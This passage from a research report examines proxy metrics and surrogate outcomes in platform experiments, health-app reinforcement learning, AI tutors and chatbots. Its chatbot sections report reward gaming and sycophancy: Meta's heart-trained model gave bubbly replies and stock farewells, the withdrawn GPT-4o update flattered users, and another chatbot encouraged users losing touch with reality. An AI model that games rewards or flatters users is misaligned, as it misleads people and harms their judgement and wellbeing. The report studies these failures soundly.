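Netflix has published a more systematic comparison. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, examined experiments that compared 1,098 variants of the company's recommendations with a control group. They predicted each variant's 63-day effect from the first 14 days of data, and assumed Netflix would launch a variant if its effect was positive and statistically significant. Decisions based on the 14-day predictions matched those based on the 63-day results about 95 percent of the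 time.

Most variants had no detectable effect, which makes this agreement less impressive than it sounds. Of the variants that passed at 14 days, 79 percent also passed at 63 days, but only 65 percent of those that passed at 63 days had passed at 14. Together, these figures imply that about one variant in ten passed at 63 days, so a rule of never launching would have matched the later decision about 90 percent of the time.

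Still, no variant that passed at 14 days did statistically significant harm over 63 days. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up for the missed improvements by running about 53 percent more experiments (1 / 0.65 ≈ 1.54), and switching to two-week tests could allow up to four times as many.

The Netflix prediction used only early values of the outcome itself. The workshop's experts found this kind of proxy hard to beat, although they mostly judged it by whether it led to the same decision as the long-term outcome, which is easier than predicting the size of the effect. It succeeds partly because the long-term average includes the early values. The first 14 days make up 14 / 63 ≈ 22 percent of the 63-day average, just as early employment was part of the nine-year average in Riverside. The approach works less well for radically new products and for rare events such as booking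 a holiday, which few users will do during a short test.

### Quality that users notice slowly

The experts did identify some changes whose effects are more likely to reverse, such as getting more money from a game's players, which raises revenue until they leave, and changing the quality or relevance of what people see. The table shows four examples. The notification experiment comes from the same workshop. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the other Facebook experiment and YouTube's. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) reports the one at Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

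| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher than in the control group after a year |
| Facebook used fewer quality signals to rank posts | Posts viewed rose by about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos | Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks | Watch time was higher than in the holdout after three months |
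| Bing deliberately used a worse ranking | Visits per user rose for three days | Visits fell, a clear effect only after almost two weeks |

In each case, people probably needed time to learn that the quality had changed. A reader clicks on a misleading headline before she finds out that the article is worthless, and she may be disappointed many times before she opens the app less often. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match but clicks on one video after another and finds only people talking about it. Every click makes the recommendations look successful. When YouTube began to consider how long people watched, views immediately fell by 20 percent, but the company kept the change because it believed viewers were getting more value.

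The early measures would have led Facebook and YouTube to reject improvements, and Facebook and Bing to accept changes that drove people away. Facebook's two-year result calls for some caution because platforms often keep updating the service during a long experiment. Part of the later difference may come from improvements that the group with fewer quality signals did not receive.

An experiment at Bing shows why the choice of early measure matters. For 47 days in 2011, a random group drawn from 2.2 million users got results from an older, less accurate ranking system. Someone who searched for "yahoo email" might see Yahoo's general homepage, a how-to article and a Wikipedia page above anything that looked like the login page. Among users who had encountered seriously worse results, visits fell by about 5 percent within days and by 20 percent at the lowest point.

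Total visits took almost two weeks to show the damage, but other measures showed it from the first day. Users needed over 2 percent more queries per visit. They were also less likely to click on a result and stay there for more than 30 seconds, which suggests they weren't finding what they wanted. Queries, like visits, measure activity, so a team that wanted more activity could easily have mistaken the extra queries for success. Kohavi (2012) describes a bug that gave Bing's users very poor results but raised queries per user by more than 10 percent and also increased revenue.

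### Learning a proxy from past experiments

A platform can build a surrogate index from records of its users, as economists did for job training. But the workshop's experts expect shared causes to bias such an index. Free time, for example, makes people use an app heavily both this week and next year.

Researchers used Pandora's 21-month advertising experiment to check methods of this kind against the true effects. Even methods with detailed statistical controls often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and some gave the wrong direction. Two organisations at the workshop reported that indices built from user records usually led to the right launch decisions. But the experts preferred to learn from past experiments when a platform had enough of them, much as medical researchers use trial-level association.

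*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past experiments to compare a new proxy with its old one. The new proxy did better, and the company has since calculated it for 257 experiments. In *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), Hartog, Lei and colleagues used 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to predict effects on day 55 from the first 20 days. Their method finds past experiments in which the effect followed a similar early path and uses them to estimate how the new effect is likely to develop. It doesn't require the surrogacy condition, which their data appeared to violate, but it assumes that the new experiment resembles some of the old ones.

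Comparing effects across experiments can also mislead, because chance differences between groups affect both the early and late measures, as may have happened on ASSISTments. If a company ran 200 experiments on changes that did nothing, groups that happened to contain more heavy users would use the app more both in the first week and two months later. An analyst would then find a strong relationship between the estimated early and late effects.

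In real experiments, true effects and chance errors are mixed. If the treatment affects the outcome only through the proxy, the slope the analyst finds is

(true slope × V + user slope × N) / (V + N),

where V is the variance of the true effects on the proxy and N is the variance of the chance errors in measuring them. The user slope is the link between proxy and outcome among individual users. In the earlier example of diligent pupils, the causal slope was 0.1 and the slope in the records was 0.5. If V and N are equal, the analyst gets (0.1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.3, three times the true value. Larger experiments reduce the error because they make N smaller.

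Another remedy is to split each experiment's users randomly into two halves, then measure the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other. The change has the same true effect in both halves, but a chance surplus of heavy users in one half doesn't affect the measurement in the other, so the false relationship disappears.

Noise in the proxy still pulls the slope towards zero. Each half has half as many users, which doubles N, so the slope becomes 0.1 × 1 / (1 + 2) ≈ 0.033. That is the right multiplier for a forecast based on an equally noisy measurement. To recover the true slope, the analyst divides by the share of the variation in measured proxy effects that comes from true effects. She can estimate this share by comparing the proxy effects in the two halves. Here it is a third, so the true slope is 0.033 / (1/3) = 0.1. The analyst could use the same approach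 to estimate how much of the ASSISTments correlation came from chance.

Sometimes an experiment measures both the proxy and the long-term outcome, but doesn't measure the outcome precisely enough to detect small effects. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) works out how to combine the two measurements. A better proxy should get more weight, but the weight should shift towards the outcome as the experiment grows, leaving the proxy with none if the data were unlimited.

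A job-training course ends, but most platform changes are permanent. A new ranking keeps affecting people after the experiment is over, so a prediction based only on what happened during the experiment can miss part of the effect. An AI tutor used all year poses the same problem. In *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) address this by predicting one period at a time, with the treatment still in place, and starting each prediction from the previous one. In two experiments with millions of users of the Chinese app WeChat, this reduced the bias by about 32 to 83 percent compared with a baseline method.

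### When a team aims at the proxy

A proxy that has worked in many experiments can fail once a product team starts trying to raise it. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where, in past experiments, changes that increased use on day 7 also increased use on day 60. A team then sends everyone a notification every seven days. More people open the app on day 7, but only because the notification reminded them. The earlier changes may have raised use by making the app more worth opening, which the notifications don't do.

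Comparability fails here even if the users are the same as before, because the team has found a new way to move the proxy. Most of the experts therefore thought an index works only for the kind of experiment that produced it. An index learned from experiments on notifications could be very misleading for experiments on rankings, and it can go out of date even for notifications as teams try new kinds. At least one participant thought broader measures could work across kinds of experiment. Both views are reasonable if a measure's reliability depends on whether the changes being tested affect people in the same way.

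The developers of an AI tutor could make the same mistake. Suppose they find that teaching methods that raise scores on a quiz after two weeks also raise exam results. If they then have the tutor go over the quiz questions with students the evening before the quiz, quiz scores will rise, but there is little reason to expect better exam results.

### Does this apply to teaching and therapy?

Online platforms have had success using early measures of a long-term outcome as proxies for it. This supports judging an AI tutor by tests that pupils take without help some time after the tutoring, since these are early measures of what pupils should be able to do years later.

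The finding that reversals are rare is harder to apply because "long-term" at Netflix meant 63 days, which is less than a school term. A follow-up that short would have missed the harm from pre-K in Tennessee.

Platforms also learn of poor quality partly because users leave. A pupil whose school requires her to use an AI tutor can't leave, and like the students in Contractor and Reyes's trial, she may be a poor judge of how much it helps her learn. In therapy, people may leave because they have recovered, so a long experiment that measured only use could be as misleading as a short one.

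Platforms have occasionally measured well-being itself. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to rankings typically shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, an experiment needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,300 people in each group.

In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to study ranking changes meant to encourage meaningful social interaction. It found no difference in general well-being between users who had the changes and a holdout group that went without them for six months. That doesn't rule out large effects on a few people. For example, videos about dieting may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. Tutoring and therapy should have larger average effects than a new ranking, so researchers can study them with fewer people,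 but researchers would still need to look separately at the people most at risk.

The long experiments are also unrepresentative, because platforms tend to stop tests early when the results are very good or very bad, and often reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. Platforms therefore have less evidence about how the effects of harmful changes develop over time. The workshop's experts acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects change is scarce. Most of them work for the platforms, which know far more about these experiments than outsiders do but also choose what to publish. Facebook's experiment with fewer quality signals is public partly because someone leaked internal documents.

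## Health apps and chatbots that learn from the proxy

Some health apps and chatbots adjust themselves, whereas people design an online platform's new ranking and decide whether to keep it after a test. These apps and chatbots often use reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually chooses actions with higher rewards more often. The developers decide what the reward measures. If they choose a proxy, the software will search for whatever raises it, including methods that nobody would have thought to test.

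### Proximal and distal outcomes

Designers of health apps call the early measure a proximal outcome and the long-run outcome a distal one. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team behind HeartSteps, an app for people who get little exercise, chose a proximal outcome. The app suggests activities such as a walk of two to five minutes, and its distal outcome is long-term physical activity. The team judged each suggestion by the steps a person took in the next 30 minutes. They thought 15 minutes might leave people too little time to act, while a full hour would include so much other walking that the effect of a short walk would be hard to detect.

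A micro-randomised trial, which randomises the same person repeatedly, measured the effect of the app's suggestions. Five times a day for 42 days, the app randomly sent or withheld a suggestion. That gives up to 210 randomised decisions per person, so even a fairly small trial can measure the effect of a suggestion over the next half hour. But everyone in the trial receives some suggestions, so it can't show how someone would have fared after months without any.

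Qian and colleagues give three reasons why the proximal outcome might improve without the distal one. The extra steps may be too few to matter. The designers may be wrong about how one outcome leads to the other. Or people may compensate, for example by walking 300 extra steps after a lunchtime suggestion and 300 fewer that evening.

Some apps have a proximal outcome that is less directly related to health than step counts are. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Cheng, Abraham and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned series of trials of Wysa for Chronic Pain, a therapy chatbot. The proximal outcome is engagement with the app after a notification, and the distal outcome is a score for depression and anxiety. The researchers will refine the notifications until changes no longer improve immediate engagement, or until they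 have run five trials. They also plan to measure symptoms, which is essential because nobody has established that using a therapy chatbot more makes people healthier.

### Oralytics, a toothbrushing coach

Oralytics is an app meant to prevent dental disease by getting people to brush better. A Bluetooth toothbrush records each session, and twice a day an algorithm decides whether to send the person a prompt. Dental disease takes much longer to develop than the 70 days each person spent in the first trial, so the algorithm learns from the brushing data instead.

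Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, explain the planned reward. If someone brushes for B seconds and presses too hard for P of them, the session scores

Q = min(B − P, 180),

so nobody earns extra for brushing longer than three minutes.

An algorithm that maximised Q alone might send a prompt whenever it could help slightly, until people stopped reading them. It could not learn to hold back, because it was a contextual bandit, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that considers only the immediate reward. The researchers wanted something simple because each person would supply only 140 decisions, too few to learn how today's prompt affects next week's. So they subtracted a cost whenever the algorithm sent a prompt:

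- 100 points if the person had recently averaged more than 111 seconds of good brushing and had received prompts on more than about half of recent occasions
- 100 points if the person had received prompts on more than about 80 percent of recent occasions, however well they brushed

Suppose a woman usually scores 120 and has been getting prompts 60 percent of the time. Another prompt carries a penalty of 100 points, so it is worth sending only if it adds more than 100 seconds. Her score is capped at 180, so the prompt can add at most 60, and the algorithm does better by not sending it.

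Experts chose the thresholds, and the researchers used simulations to choose the two 100-point weights. Their brushing records came from 13 people who had received no prompts, so the researchers had to assume how much prompts would help. They also assumed that people who got too many prompts would lose a fifth, half or all of their responsiveness for at least a week. In every version of the simulation, the algorithm with no penalty term produced the worst brushing.

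This result supports the cost term less than it seems to, because the simulated people tired of prompts at exactly the thresholds that the cost term penalised. The simulation shows that the penalty helps if people tire in this way, but only a trial with real people could show whether they do.

The first trial ran in Los Angeles from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 people, 72 of whom had usable data. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked whether the algorithm had really learned when prompts help. For each of 16 situations, they reran the algorithm in 500 simulated trials where prompts had no effect in that situation, then compared the results with the real trial.

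The algorithm learned some real patterns. Evening prompts helped people who had been brushing for only about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. Morning prompts did not help people who were already averaging about 100 seconds, had received more prompts and had opened the app. But an apparent benefit of morning prompts for poor brushers was probably due to chance.

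These results concern what the algorithm learned. Trella and colleagues left the effect of the prompts on people's brushing to a separate analysis. The trial also can't show whether the app as a whole is better than no app, because its registry entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, describes a single group, with no one assigned to receive no prompts at all.

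Many of the prompts also came too late. The app timed them by the brushing hours people had reported at the start. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, found 1,808 half-days in which someone both received a prompt and brushed, and in 47.6 percent of them the brushing came first. The algorithm therefore often credited a prompt with brushing that had already happened. Because chance partly determined who got a prompt, this would make a real benefit look smaller without creating a false one.

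Gullapalli and colleagues have built a version that keeps updating its estimate of when each person brushes, and an ongoing randomised trial uses it. Tundra Space's registry entry, *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, lists a randomised trial of digital coaching with 230 people, due to finish in September 2027. The trial will examine how often and how long people brush, which are only proxies for dental health.

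### Spreading a weekly reward over twelve decisions

The Oralytics cost term is a guess about future annoyance. Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, describe a more ambitious approach for ADAPT, a trial of an activity app that was due to begin in autumn 2026. An algorithm will send suggestions to 75 people for 36 weeks. Its reward comes from a weekly questionnaire about how people feel when they are active, because people who enjoy exercise tend to do more of it later. The algorithm makes two decisions a day from Monday to Saturday, so it has to work out which of 12 decisions affected a single weekly score.

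The researchers use a causal diagram, in which experts have drawn arrows from causes to effects. On one path, a suggestion leads to more steps in the next four hours and makes people expect activity to feel better, which raises the next weekly score. On the other, too many suggestions make people open the app less, stop wearing the activity tracker and skip surveys. They then find the app less useful and feel worse about activity a week later. One version of the algorithm divides the weekly score among the 12 decisions according to what followed each one. If a long walk followed Tuesday's suggestion and nothing followed Friday's, Tuesday's would tend to get more credit.

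Another version adds an early warning of annoyance to the reward:

reward = F(next week) + γ × U(next week) − U(this week).

F is the person's feelings about activity, U is how useful they find the app, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later weeks less weight. The first week contributes γU₁ − U₀. The second, after discounting, contributes γ²U₂ − γU₁, which cancels the γU₁ from the first. Over infinitely many weeks, every term cancels except −U₀, the starting value, which no suggestion can change. So the algorithm learns about annoyance sooner, but raising usefulness for its own sake adds nothing to its long-run reward. In a 36-week trial, the cancellation is only approximate.

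If the experts' diagram leaves out an important path, such as an injury from doing too much, the algorithm will credit the wrong decisions. And the weekly score is still a proxy. People who feel better about exercise do more of it later, but that doesn't prove that an app that makes people feel better about exercise will keep them active for years.

### Chatbots trained on quick ratings

Developers of chat assistants usually train them partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this works when someone can see at once whether an answer is good, for example because the code runs. It works less well when people ask about relationships or hard decisions, where the answer they want to hear may not be the one that helps them.

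Meta has tried training on the reactions of its chatbot's users, who mark about one reply in 1,000 with a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as a reward. They gave hearts a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In a live test, the smaller weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent and the larger one by 28 percent. If one reply in 1,000 got a heart before, the larger gain is about three more hearts per 10,000 replies.

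Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The replies became bubblier, and too much emphasis on hearts produced repeated endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart when they close a pleasant conversation, which probably explains the goodbyes. In the old data, a warm farewell signaled that the conversation had gone well, but adding one to every reply doesn't improve the conversation.

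Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. This is only a correlation among users, and activity in the second week is itself a proxy for whether they benefited.

OpenAI had a similar problem in late April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them so readily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

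Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree sycophancy. Anderson and colleagues cite experiments by Myra Cheng and others, published in *Science* in 2026, in which participants asked an AI for advice about conflicts with other people. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who got more critical answers. Yet they rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use that AI again. A company that relied on these ratings would therefore have picked the AI that left people less willing to make up. The experiments measured what people intended to do, so they don't show how many relationships suffered.

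### What selection does to a proxy

These are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it to control something. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish several ways this can happen. The simplest can occur without anyone gaming the measure, because the option with the highest score is likely to be one whose score is too high by chance.

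Suppose a company tests many versions of a chatbot. Their true effects on users follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and user ratings add an unrelated error with a variance of 3. The ratings then have a variance of 1 + 3 = 4, a quarter of which comes from true effects. So on average, a quarter of the top-rated version's lead over the average rating reflects its true effect.

| Versions tried | Rating of the best one | Its true worth | Overstatement |
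|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

The ratings become more misleading as the company tries more versions, but users still end up better off, getting twice the benefit from a search of 1,000 versions as from a search of 10. If the errors come from chance, new users will rate the winner at about 1.6, which will reveal the overstatement. But if the errors come from a lasting fondness for flattery, the rating will stay at 6.5 no matter how many new users try it.

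A longer search makes users worse off only if something else goes wrong, such as the errors being heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose that, on average, one version in 1,000 has a quirk that adds 20 points to its rating and nothing to its worth. A search of 100 versions rarely includes one with the quirk, and its winner is worth about 1.1 on average. A search of 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one, in which case a version with the quirk will win. The winner's average worth therefore falls to about 0.7.

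Another possibility is that raising the proxy uses up something else of value. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two goods, x and y, and a total value of x + y. Limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. For a chatbot, x might be comfort tonight and y the ability to cope alone. Suppose a user starts with 3 of each, for a total of 6, and the software can measure only x.

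At first there are resources to spare, so x can rise to 3.58 without reducing y, and the total rises to 6.58. After that, every gain in x reduces y, until the software stops at x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. Developers tracking only x, the proxy, would have seen improvement throughout. Neth points out that maximising a proxy doesn't always do harm. If the user had started with 2 of each, the same process would have raised the total from 4 to 4.25.

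Software can also raise ratings by changing how people answer. A chatbot might convince a lonely man that nobody else understands him, and he would then rate it highly while his friendships lapsed. In the Thai parenting trial, caregivers may have reported more abuse because they had become more aware of it, although nobody had designed the programme to change their answers. Reinforcement learning based on such reports would reward any message that led caregivers to report less abuse, whether or not their behaviour improved.

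### Asking for ratings later

People usually rate advice before they have tried it, so one remedy is to ask them again afterwards. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that does this. It prompts people to rate a conversation with a chatbot, detects a later related event such as a booking confirmation, and then prompts them to keep or change the rating. Over two weeks, eight people had 182 conversations and gave 71 follow-up ratings. When they changed their rating of how much they trusted an answer, they usually lowered it, often after checking other sources. Eight people are too few to show how common this is, and the researchers did not use the ratings to train a chatbot.

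Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots on feedback given in hindsight. They had an AI simulate what would happen to someone who followed the advice, and based the feedback on that simulation instead of waiting for real consequences. In an experiment with human users, these chatbots were better at helping people achieve their goals than chatbots trained on immediate feedback, and earned higher satisfaction ratings.

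This is encouraging for advice whose consequences are easy to predict, such as whether a product has the features a shopper needs. It is harder to simulate how a year of nightly reassurance will affect an anxious person, and training could reward a model for exploiting any mistakes in the simulation. People can also misjudge help after living with its real consequences. Many of the Cambridge-Somerville men still spoke well of their counsellors 30 years later, although as a group they had fared worse than the control group.

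### Long-term benefit and people's own choices

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google argue that training AI on momentary approval is short-sighted. They point out that users notice benefits such as less effort, relief from distress or company immediately. The possible harms, such as weaker skills, dependence and less patience with other people, build up over many conversations and don't show up in the rating of any one of them. Training therefore rewards whatever provides the quick benefits, even if the harms are larger. One study they cite followed cancer specialists who used AI for a year and found that they became more productive at first but gradually lost expertise.

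Much of Denton and colleagues' evidence concerns the effects of using AI, and doesn't compare AI trained on quick ratings with AI trained on anything else. They accept that training is only one cause of these risks. They also cite lasting benefits, including less chronic loneliness among AI companion users with a moderate number of friends. Their argument is a strong reason to measure long-term effects, but it doesn't establish how much harm current training does.

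Developers who stop relying on users' approval might end up imposing their own view of what is good for people. Users often know things that developers don't. A father who asks for a quick answer while his baby is crying may have no use for a chatbot that tries to teach him parenting skills. People also disagree about how much comfort, ambition or independence makes for a good life, and a single company would be deciding this for millions of them. Its measure of well-being would be another proxy, open to the same failures, and users would find it harder to correct if the company had already decided that their complaints were short-sighted.

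Anderson and colleagues try to avoid this by making the long-term mode optional. Users would choose between an assistant that carries out requests, one that thinks problems through with them, and a coach that challenges them. The coach would have to give reasons for disagreeing, and the user could overrule it. Developers would judge this mode by measures such as users' regret and their progress towards their own goals. This answers much of the objection, because someone who chooses a coach has asked for advice they may not want to hear.

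A coach that users choose does less for people whose judgement fails during the conversation. Anderson and colleagues describe press reports of users who stopped sleeping and lost touch with reality while a chatbot kept encouraging them. Someone in that state may overrule the coach or may never have chosen one, so every mode needs some protection.

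## What an AI should verify before acting on a proxy

AI tutors and therapy chatbots can't avoid proxies altogether, because their users need help before long-term outcomes can be measured. But six checks would catch many of the failures described so far. Some come from published guidance or statistical theory, and others are inferences from the cases.

| Check | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the long-run outcome and who chose it | Naming it: published checklist for health apps. Who chose it: inference |
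| 2. State the path from action to outcome, and what could bypass the proxy | Same checklist, and the surrogacy condition |
| 3. Find past interventions of the same kind that measured both proxy and outcome | Medicine's method of validating surrogates |
| 4. Check that people, dose and setting match | People and setting: comparability. Dose: inference |
| 5. Measure likely harms directly | FDA rules for diabetes drugs. Applying this to tutoring and advice: inference |
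| 6. Limit how hard the software optimises the proxy | Inference |

*Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* (Bidargaddi, Schrader and colleagues, 2020) includes a checklist for teams that build mental health apps. The checklist starts with which long-term health outcome the app is meant to improve, how the early measure relates to that outcome and what connects the two. Bidargaddi and colleagues consider it crucial that the link is already well established. In their own example, the team tested prompts on 1,255 app users over 89 days and judged each prompt by whether the person engaged with a self-reflection exercise within 24 hours. This can show which prompts get people to reflect, but the team would need other evidence that reflecting makes them healthier.

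Developers should also record who chose the outcome. A school may want higher exam marks, a pupil may want to stop dreading maths, and the company may want the school to renew its contract. An AI can do part of this check itself by asking the person what they hope will be different in a year. Most of the other checks require data that only its developers have.

For the algebra tutor, the path might be that seeing a worked step helps a pupil finish more problems, which makes her more fluent and so better able to solve equations alone later. The developers then list what the worked step might change without changing her score, such as how much practice she gets at being stuck. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that developers have to argue this point again for each problem, even when they use several proxies.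 Randomising the hints doesn't rule out a shared cause of the score and the later skill, such as diligence.

*Application of Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in Dietary Health Management* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of adaptive diet apps, with 2,948 participants in total. Early measures such as fruit and vegetable intake, salt intake and meal tracking improved fairly consistently. Weight, blood pressure and blood sugar improved in some studies, but most found no clear advantage over the comparison group. The studies averaged about 150 participants each, so many could have missed a modest benefit, but the developer of a new diet app still could not assume that people who track more meals will lose weight.

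The amount of use matters as well as the people and setting. A trial in which pupils used a tutor for half an hour a week is weak evidence about pupils who do all their homework with it.

Some harms are too rare to measure in a trial. If none of n users comes to harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. So a trial of 300 people with no suicide attempts can't rule out a rate of 1 in 100. Developers of a therapy chatbot therefore also need a way to detect individual cases. Bidargaddi and colleagues advise that, for some groups of users, experts should set a symptom level at which a clinician contacts the person directly.

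The last check matters because a long search for the highest score tends to find versions with misleading scores, as with the chatbot ratings in the previous section. Developers can compare fewer versions or cap the reward, as in the toothbrushing app. They can also test the highest-scoring version on new users, with a measure it was never optimized to raise.

A proxy that fails a check may still be good enough for a smaller decision. A tutor can use practice scores to choose which topic to go over tomorrow, even if the scores can't show which teaching method is best.

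### One prediction, three decisions

Suppose a new teaching method raises practice scores by 0.3 SD, and past trials of similar methods gave the same line as the earlier drug example. The predicted effect on later ability is

0.4 × 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.07 SD.

The prediction error has a standard deviation of 0.1, so zero is 0.7 standard deviations below the prediction. If the errors follow a bell curve, the method has about a 24 percent chance of doing harm. A proxy effect of 0.3 is also far below 0.62, the surrogate threshold effect for this line.

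The method is still worth using unless a loss matters more than about six times as much as an equal gain. Multiplying each possible gain by its probability and adding up the results gives 0.084 SD. The same calculation for the losses gives 0.014 SD, which is one sixth as much.

If the new method only changes how the tutor words its hints, the developers should probably launch it. They can reverse it in an afternoon, and if it does harm, the average loss is about 0.06 SD for pupils who used it all along, and presumably less for those who used it for a few weeks. They should still test pupils later without hints, because otherwise they won't find out if they need to reverse the change.

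A term-long curriculum is harder to undo, because a pupil goes through that term only once. The prediction also leaves out the learning pupils lose when teachers retrain and the school drops other material. If that loss is equivalent to 0.03 SD, the expected net gain falls to 0.04 SD and the chance of a net loss rises to about 34 percent. The school would do better to try the curriculum in some classes, chosen at random, and test all the pupils again the following term.

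Now suppose the same numbers applied to moving patients with depression from an established treatment to a new one that an AI delivers. A loss here could mean a relapse or a suicide, so it could easily matter more than six times as much as an equal gain. The AI should wait for a trial that has measured patients' symptoms and daily lives months later, rather than make the switch because of a proxy, and it should involve a clinician. The decision would be different for someone with mild symptoms who has no other treatment to lose.

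### Holdouts and stopping rules

Suppose the developers launch the new hints to a million users but keep a random 1 percent on the old ones. If they can test everyone later, the smallest effect they have an 80 percent chance of detecting is

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/10,000 + 1/990,000) ≈ 0.028 SD.

That is well below the predicted 0.07, so a small holdout could show whether the prediction was roughly right. If only a fifth of each group takes the later test, the smallest effect the developers could expect to detect rises to about 0.063 SD, only just below the predicted gain.

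Missing users can also bias the result. Suppose the new hints have no effect on ability but frustrate weaker pupils, so that 10 percent of the pupils who get them leave. If those pupils would have scored 1 SD below average, the average of the rest rises by

0.1 × 1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11 SD.

The developers would see a gain four times as large as the smallest one they could detect, even though there was no real gain. Adding more users would make them more confident in this result without correcting it.

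Developers should follow up people who leave. A therapy app that sends its questionnaires only inside the app will miss everyone who has deleted it, so it should ask for another way to reach people when they sign up. If thousands have left, the developers can choose a few hundred at random, try hard to reach them, and use their results to estimate the results of the others who left. They also have to give both groups the same test after the same delay.

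The developers should decide before the launch what results would make them stop. If they check an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval ten times as the data come in, they have about a 19 percent chance of seeing a significant effect at least once even if the hints do nothing. They might write a rule to withdraw the hints if the later test shows clear harm at any of three planned dates, and to suspend them immediately if serious complaints pass a set number. High practice scores should never be a reason to end the holdout, because the holdout tests whether those scores can be trusted.

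Large platforms have enough users to run long experiments that test a proxy, but they often don't. *Evaluating for the long term* reports that companies run so few long experiments that attempts to validate a proxy often have little power to detect wrong assumptions.

### Withholding help and asking for consent

A holdout keeps some people from something that will probably help them. In the example, each of the 10,000 pupils in the holdout gives up an expected gain of 0.07 SD, although there is a 24 percent chance that they are better off without the new method. This seems fair when the benefit is uncertain, the stakes are low and the holdout is chosen at random. People with depression who are placed in a holdout should receive an established treatment. If the new method works, the developers should promptly offer it to the holdout.

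Consent is more difficult. Changing every pupil's hints without a holdout is also an experiment, but nobody learns anything from it. That is a good reason to have a holdout, though it doesn't excuse keeping the holdout secret. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in English schools that relied on headteachers' consent because the activities were low-risk and part of routine teaching. The paper points out that asking each parent to opt in can bias a study, as may have happened in Tennessee.

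That reasoning is sensible for four weeks of science revision. It is much weaker for a therapy chatbot, whose users may be in distress and telling it things they have told nobody else. Agreeing to a long page of terms is not meaningful consent to an experiment on their treatment. It would be fair to explain the experiment in a few plain sentences and let people decline without losing the service. If they decline before the random assignment, the two groups remain comparable.

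### Why personalisation needs more evidence

A proxy can be reliable enough to choose between two methods for a whole school and still lead an AI to help the wrong pupils. In *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the correlation between proxy and outcome can be as close to 1 as you like, yet the treatment improves everyone's proxy and worsens everyone's outcome. This happens because a background trait affects both measures so strongly that it hides the treatment's effect.

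Another of their examples is more surprising, because the treatment improves both the proxy and the outcome for everyone. Here it is with invented numbers for a weekly call from a human tutor:

| Pupils | Effect on practice score | Effect on later ability |
|---|---|---|
| Confident half | +0.3 SD | +0.1 SD |
| Struggling half | +0.2 SD | +0.2 SD |

Suppose the school can provide calls for only half of its pupils. An AI that allocates them by predicted gain in practice scores will choose the confident half, which raises later ability by an average of 0.05 SD across the school. Choosing the struggling half would raise it by 0.10 SD, and choosing at random would raise it by 0.075 SD. So the AI does worse than random selection, even though the proxy correctly showed that the calls help everybody.

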